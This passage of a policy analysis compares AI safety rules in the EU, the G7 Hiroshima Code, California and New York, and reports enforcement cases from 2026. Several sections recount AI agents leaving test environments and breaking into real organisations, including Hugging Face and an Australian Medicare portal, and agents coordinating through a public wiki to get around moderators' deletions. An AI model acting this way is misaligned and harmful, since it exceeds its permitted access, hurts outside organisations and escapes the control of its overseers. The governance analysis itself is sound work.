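To be legally presumed to comply with the Act, a company has to meet a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Signing the code does not create this presumption. A company that neither signs nor meets such a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, it has to write its own account of how it tests its models, handles incidents and protects its weights, without knowing in advance whether the Commission will accept that account.

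The European Parliament's research service describes the code as a non-binding document that offers guidance on binding obligations (EPRS, 2025). For example, if a signatory reported a cyberattack by its model after nine days, missing the code's five-day limit, the Commission could not fine the company for breaking the code. It would have to establish that nine days was an "undue delay" under the Act. The missed deadline would be strong evidence, but the company could argue that it had needed the time to find out what happened.

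### Who signed, and the case against signing

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list on the European Commission's website has since become shorter, with 21 full signatories.

| Position | Companies | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others | Varied; Google signed despite concerns about copyright, trade secrets and slower approvals |
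| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI | Supports AI safety but considers the other parts harmful to innovation |
| Declined | Meta | Legal uncertainty, and measures that go beyond the Act |

DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. In a statement reproduced in Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*, xAI called the copyright provisions "an over-reach". xAI signed only part of the code, but it must still show by other means that it fulfils the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

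Meta raised a broader objection in July 2025, when Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. The Commission says that the code only helps providers meet duties already in the Act, and that providers who dislike it can comply in another way.

The Commission is right about the law, but Meta has a point about how the code works in practice. Some of the code's measures are more specific than the Act. Article 55, for example, requires red-teaming but does not mention outside evaluators, whom the code normally requires. A company that declines to sign may also find the code hard to avoid. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected companies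 by August 2026 to have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". If the AI Office does measure every company against the three chapters, Meta can choose its own methods but must still cover the same subjects.

The complaint about legal uncertainty is weaker, because without the code a developer would have to guess what "adequate" and "undue delay" mean. Meta has chosen to rely on its own interpretation of these terms more than its competitors have.

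### The safety chapter and the Hiroshima Code

Both texts cover testing, incidents and security, but the European chapter specifies much more precisely what a developer should do and whom it should inform.

| | Hiroshima Code | Safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Attention to seven listed risks, "as appropriate" | Four risks in every case, plus a structured search for others |
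| Outside evaluation | Independent testing, with no detail | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Incident reporting | Sharing of information, with no deadline | First report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days |
| Security of weights | Secure environment and limited access | A written security goal that specifies the expected attackers, and detailed measures |

Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories develop scenarios for each risk, such as a criminal group using the model to attack a hospital, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The G7 text is more explicit about bias and breaches of privacy, which are on the Hiroshima list but not among the four. Signatories consider them when they look for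 other risks.

The Hiroshima Code calls for testing at several checkpoints but doesn't specify when they should occur. Signatories to the EU code set "trigger points" for lighter evaluations during a model's development and use. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe these as computing-power thresholds, but a company can also base them on dates, stages of development or new groups of users.

A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole because the company runs the search. After release, signatories also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering.

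The deadlines for a first incident report depend on the harm:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

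A signatory must plan its security against at least insiders and outside attackers that do not work for a state. It should know which devices hold the weights, restrict access to the weights and test its own defences. These duties end once a company has published the weights, so the code, like the Hiroshima text, allows for open models. The code is less clear about foreign intelligence services, which a company has to plan for only if it expects them to attack.

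The code's most important similarity to the Seoul pledge is that each company still decides which risks are acceptable. A company that finds a risk unacceptable must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model until it has added safeguards and assessed the risk again. The developer whose model can find and exploit unknown flaws in server software would have to assess that ability as a cyberattack risk and bring in outside evaluators. It could still conclude that the risk was acceptable, but it would have to report its reasoning to the regulator, the AI Office.

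If that developer kept the model for its own engineers instead, it would not need to publish a report under the Hiroshima Code. In the EU, its duties would depend on how the engineers used the model. According to the Commission's FAQ on its guidelines, the rules apply to models that a company uses for internal processes "essential for providing a product or service to third parties". A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might well meet that test, but one that engineers only experiment with would not.

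### Did the drafters use the Hiroshima Code?

Article 56 of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, tells the AI Office to support codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The drafters referred to this requirement several times in the first draft, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. In the third, they wrote that international approaches continued to inform their work, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But the final text does not appear to cite the Hiroshima Code by name, and "international approaches" could equally mean the work of national AI safety institutes or standards bodies.

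The influence on the Act itself, which members of the European Parliament described to CSIS, is much easier to trace. Recital 110, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, lists the risks that "international approaches have so far identified". The list follows the Hiroshima Code almost word for word, including a missing comma between "design" and "acquisition". Among the risks are models "making copies of themselves" and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city".

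Recitals do not create duties, but they help courts and officials interpret the duties in the articles. A phrase that American companies accepted voluntarily in July 2023 appeared in the G7's code and then, within a year, in the preamble of a European law. The code of practice's drafters worked from that law, so they had access to the G7's list even if they did not consult the Hiroshima Code.

### What the EU delayed in 2026

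In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on the 27th. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that compliance had been more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

The main delay is to the rules for high-risk systems. These will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Omnibus also softened the duty to train staff to use AI. But it also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

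The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's official edition marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and Articles 51 and 53 have no marks. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but that deadline was already in the original Act.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, a binding version of the Hiroshima Code's point on provenance. This requirement began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a separate code of practice on how to mark content.

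### The first enforcement steps

The Commission could not enforce the rules on models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce risks or take the model off the market. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The 15 million euro limit applies only to companies with a turnover below 500 million euros.

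The Commission has few people to do this work. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In November, civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to fund more capacity. Uuk (2026) summarises their letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The signatories warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want officials to be able to check claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its models did in tests.

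In July 2026, before the Act's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

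On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that providers should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall over specific incidents.

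Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

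In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By 6 December, it had announced no formal investigations or fines under these rules.

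The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover the incidents. Both occurred during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

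The defence looks strong if a company never releases the model. It is weaker if the company puts the same model on the EU market before or after the test, because it must then assess the risks of a model whose development has already harmed outsiders. If the exemption covers both situations, the Commission will have no power under these rules over a test that goes wrong, even when the model breaks into a company in the EU.

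## State laws in California and New York

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU AI Act. California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

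Both legislatures acknowledged in their findings that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. But they found that some developers reported too little or too inconsistently, and concluded that reporting had to become mandatory.

### Fifteen months of federal reporting

On 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published the Hiroshima Code, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industries important to national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

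The order required developers to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of their red-teaming. This turned parts of several White House commitments into a duty to report. The order did not require companies to publish anything or to hold back a dangerous model.

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from AI developers, but it never finalized the rule. The California and New York laws both use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

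### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which is called preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from some states.

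An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can do so, and it has contested every federal attempt since that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which is more than either state requires. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections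 for Three Years* (2026). Congress does not appear to have passed this or any comparable bill by early December 2026.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception could be important because an agency can sign a contract without a vote in Congress.

### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

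AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The ten thousand chips that would reach the EU threshold in about 29 days would need about 290 days to reach California's. The largest version of Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the EU threshold but below California's.

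A company that trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must still publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

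SB 53 deals with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than 1 billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
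- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower than the Hiroshima Code's list of risks, which includes bias, disinformation and breaches of privacy. A model that can find and exploit flaws in server software poses a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if it might attack a hospital network on its own. But if it only helps a human criminal do so, the damage does not seem to count, however large, because the definition covers expert help only with weapons.

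### A company's own framework becomes binding

A large developer must write and publish a safety framework, which SB 53 calls a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practices;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them;
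3. applying safeguards based on those tests;
4. reviewing tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. securing unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
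10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

SB 53 only requires developers to describe "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law does not specify where a threshold should be or how good a safeguard must be. In this respect, it resembles the Seoul commitments.

Unlike the Seoul text, SB 53 legally requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, and California can seek a penalty if it does not. Suppose a company writes that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a launch date. Critics could cite the Seoul text in a complaint, but under SB 53 the state attorney general can sue, even if the model never harms anyone.

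Companies can limit this risk by promising less. A framework that commits the company to "consider outside testing where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. A company can also keep its stricter promises in a separate policy, because the duty to comply covers only the framework that the law requires. Anthropic already has one framework for SB 53 and similar laws alongside its older safety policy. However, SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could cover promises a company makes elsewhere. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

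A company can loosen its framework too, but it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The wording appears to let a company raise a threshold, release a model that crosses the old one, and explain the change a few weeks later.

### Reports on new models and on internal use

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can include all this in the system card, the technical document that many already publish with a new model.

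Companies may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they remove, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 also covers models that a company keeps for itself. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company with the hacking model kept it for in-house use and had assessed the risk that the model might attack someone on its own, the company would have to send the state a confidential summary of that assessment.

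### Four kinds of incident

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
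- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's model weights, the developer would therefore not have to file an incident report with California until someone was hurt. Signatories to the EU's code of practice must report such a theft within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

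The reports are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office will produce a yearly summary without names for the governor and the legislature.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation when they report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that it poses a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report every month and share reports with its directors each quarter.

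If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way anyway. But these provisions do not protect disclosures to journalists, and employees outside the risk teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01 percent of revenue. The EU could fine the same company up to $300 million. Penalties for several violations would add up, but publicity and legal costs probably deter the largest developers more than the penalties do.

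### Three White House commitments under SB 53

Public reporting is the voluntary commitment that has most fully become a legal duty. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies agreed to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, along with safety evaluations. SB 53 requires them to publish intended uses, restrictions and the results of assessments of catastrophic risk. A large developer that releases a frontier model without a report can face a penalty. The law does not require developers to report on bias or on ordinary limitations, such as how often a model invents facts, although the White House text covered both fairness and limits on performance.

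California's SB 53 makes red-teaming enforceable only indirectly. The law never uses the word and sets no minimum amount of testing, but it requires a large developer to describe in a framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities and how it approaches the use of third parties. If the developer commits to two weeks of outside red-teaming in that framework, the state can enforce the commitment, but it has nothing comparable to enforce against a developer that commits to none.

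The security of model weights falls between the two. Companies promised in 2023 to invest in protecting unreleased weights, but Wang and colleagues found less public evidence on this commitment than on any other. Large developers must now publish and follow practices for protecting weights against both insiders and outsiders. If a company wrote that two people must approve every access to the weights, an employee accessing them alone could be a violation. But a company may leave such details out of the public version for security reasons, so outsiders would rarely notice a breach, and the whistleblower rules therefore matter most here.

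### New York's final version

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. In the text from the New York State Senate (2026), the definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk are practically identical to California's, and so is a developer's duty to follow its own framework. The table shows the main differences.

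| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how a developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with owners and contact persons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
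| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on severe risks | No provisions |
| Power to add duties | Only the legislature | The regulator can consider further reporting requirements |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration. Violations carry a penalty of $1,000 a day, a small sum for a large company, in addition to any other penalties. Large developers also share the cost of the office that supervises them, which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services.

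The power of New York's office to make rules may be the most important difference in the long run. California's emergency office can recognise equivalent federal standards for incident reports, but it cannot add new duties. New York's office could, for example, require follow-up reports after an incident without asking the legislature.

Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

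### The first year of enforcement

The leading developers updated their frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. It is harder to tell how many incidents they have reported because California's first summary is not due until 2027.

In February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI broke it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as High, and the group argued that this rating triggered a requirement in OpenAI's safety framework for safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards only if the model could also work alone for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI believed it had complied and that the attorney general's office would neither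 confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute shows that SB 53 can turn an ambiguous sentence in a company's policy into a question of law. It also shows a weakness in the law, because the company wrote the sentence itself.

California's largest case so far does not seem to depend on SB 53. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed the company in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own internal policies, which is close to the new violation SB 53 created, but that law's penalty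 section provides only for fines, not for a court order to change how a company tests its models.

The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would have required the company to report few of these cases unless they caused injuries or involved the kind of deception the law describes. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of withholding details of the full set of incidents. Broader reporting duties would have given California a stronger claim to that information before it had to issue subpoenas.

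New York is still preparing. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported that the supervisory office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 and that Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". Registration opened on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

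### Too weak or too burdensome

Critics who wanted stronger laws point to what the two states gave up. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* (2025) recounts that Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024 because he considered it "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then appointed a working group whose recommendations became the basis of SB 53. The law firm Steptoe notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a kill switch for some AI. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying.

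New York's law changed even more. The June 2025 version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version omits that ban, as well as the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul justified her amendments by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. That was a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but the amended law leaves each company to supply the missing detail.

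The main reply to the safety advocates is that governments do not yet know enough to set detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence they need. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and the state checks what they say. This argument would be more convincing if the state could check more. SB 53 does not give officials access to models or require audits, and its definition of an incident excludes many of the events they could learn most from. The report acknowledges that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

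Industry and the Trump administration object that each state will write its own rules. New York largely addressed this objection by copying California, so a company could probably use one framework for both states. Both laws also let developers meet the incident rules by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state's regulator recognises one. The objection will be stronger if New York's office starts adding requirements or if other states choose different thresholds.

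Around the start of December 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta and a state senator proposed another bill, which would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

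## What a code for AI developers needs to cover

Anyone writing a code for AI developers has to choose which decisions to make and which to leave open. The California and New York laws and the EU's code of practice leave most technical decisions to the companies. If a code leaves too much open, developers cannot tell what it requires, and outsiders have no way to check whether they have complied.

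A code for AI developers needs to establish which models it covers, which risks developers should test for and when, and whether outsiders should do some of the testing. It also needs to set the point at which test results require a developer to stop. From training onward, developers have to protect the model's weights from theft. Users need published information about the model, and if something goes wrong, the authorities and the people affected need to hear about it quickly. The code also needs to provide a remedy for anyone harmed and have someone check that developers comply.

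The table applies these ten questions to the Hiroshima texts. "Settled" means the answer is specific enough to act on, and "mentioned" means the G7 raised the subject but left a key detail to the developer.

| Question | Status | What the Hiroshima texts provide |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the code cover? | Mentioned | The "most advanced" systems, with no threshold |
| Which risks must developers test for? | Settled | Seven listed risks, "as appropriate" |
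| When does testing happen? | Mentioned | At "several checkpoints", particularly before release |
| Who outside the company tests? | Mentioned | Independent testers, with no rules on their skills or access |
| When must development stop? | Mentioned | A ban on "substantial risks", with no threshold |
| How do developers guard the weights? | Mentioned | Limited access and a secure environment, but no expected attacker |
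| What do they publish? | Settled | A report on each significant release, with suggested contents |
| Who hears of incidents, and how fast? | Mentioned | Relevant authorities, "as appropriate", with no deadline |
| What redress do harmed people have? | Missing | Only a reference to UN principles on business and human rights |
| Who checks compliance? | Mentioned | A promise to develop monitoring tools |

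Developers cover most of these subjects in their own policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has headings on risk acceptance, security, outside experts and external reporting of incidents, but not on redress. It also has headings on who in the company is responsible for managing risk and how the company changes the framework. How companies change their frameworks would be a useful addition to the list, since several have loosened theirs.

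There is also international support for settling more of the questions. Rebecca Finlay, head of the Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the work on safe and trustworthy AI at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. They argue in a joint article, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They want the UN to build a common baseline from existing texts, including the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments. Such a baseline could combine the Hiroshima list of risks with the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model.

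### Anthropic's tests and "secure environments"

The G7's list includes cyberattacks, so a developer that follows the Code tests whether its models can carry them out. Anthropic was running such tests in environments built by an outside company, Irregular, when its models broke into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models gained access to three real organisations during testing. In these tests, a model tries to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the misconfiguration, and the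 two organisations Anthropic had contacted by the time of the report had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to review about 141,000 test runs. That review missed some runs, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

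Under the Code, testing "should take place in secure environments". A test environment with an unnoticed internet connection does not meet that description. But this wording would have done little to help Anthropic prevent the problem, because the G7 does not specify what the environment should be secure against. A reader in 2023 might have thought mainly of keeping thieves out, whereas the danger in Anthropic's tests was that the model could get out of the environment.

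A more useful rule might resemble the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company now asks them of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- the test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation;
- the tester looks for weaknesses in the isolation beforehand, under close human supervision;
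- the instructions specify what the model may and may not do;
- a monitor watches each run, and if the model goes out of bounds, it alerts a person and ends the exercise.

All four would fit on half a page. The first would probably have been enough here, since Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But a code could not ban internet access during all tests, because some tests need it. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, access to the live internet, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. For such tests, a code would have to require a reliable way of stopping the model.

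The Code is also unclear about who is responsible when an outsider builds the test environment. The G7 wants independent testing but addresses the Code only to organisations that develop advanced AI. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That would be a sensible default for a code, because the developer decides who may run a model without its usual safeguards.

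The incidents also expose a gap in the list of risks, one of the two subjects marked as settled. The G7's entry on cyberattacks covers what a model can do. Developers also need to test whether a model will attack a real target without authorisation. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It corrected this account in September, after concluding that the models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and that they were reckless in pursuing their task. Its pre-release checks had not revealed a problem this severe.

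Anthropic then recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how worrying the lower figure is, because the models may behave differently in a real setting. The G7 tells developers not to deploy AI in ways that pose "substantial risks", but that does not establish whether 30 percent is too high. A company that had set a threshold for this behaviour in advance, as the Seoul signatories promised to do for severe risks, could have compared the result with that threshold.

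### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody was believed to have lost personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the breach to 18 July. This was probably a mistake for 18 June, the date in California at the time. The table uses the dates in the documents.

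| Stage | Length | Rule that might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | A duty to monitor tests and training as they happen |
| From that record to an email to the agency that runs Medicare | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling those affected |
| From that email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A named office to receive such reports |

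Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. He was right, although the government caused some of the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before staff dealt with the message.

Under the Code, developers should share information about security and safety risks with public authorities "as appropriate". OpenAI eventually did so, and could claim to have followed the Code. Even a statutory deadline would have covered only part of the delay, because the EU and state deadlines start when a company learns of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred. A deadline therefore works best alongside a duty to look for incidents.

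Anthropic was much faster once it had started looking for incidents. It identified the first three on 24 July, began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. But part of the explanation it published that day was wrong, which the company later attributed partly to its wish to disclose quickly. A code could avoid forcing developers to choose between speed and accuracy by requiring the basic facts within days and an analysis of the causes later, much as the EU's code of practice does.

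### What counts as an incident

The Medicare breach was clearly an incident, but other cases are harder to classify. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki to exchange messages, and that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI did not disclose the episode until outsiders exposed it.

In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explains that it had considered the episode similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published. It also argues that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting cases that do not look like ordinary security incidents. This argument served OpenAI's interests, but it was largely true. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the deadlines in the EU's code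 do not cover this kind of event.

The Hiroshima texts do not define an incident. The Code covers "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards", but the OECD uses "AI actors" to mean people and organisations. If a model gets around its own safeguards, its developer has to rely on the more general references to safety risks and unintended capabilities.

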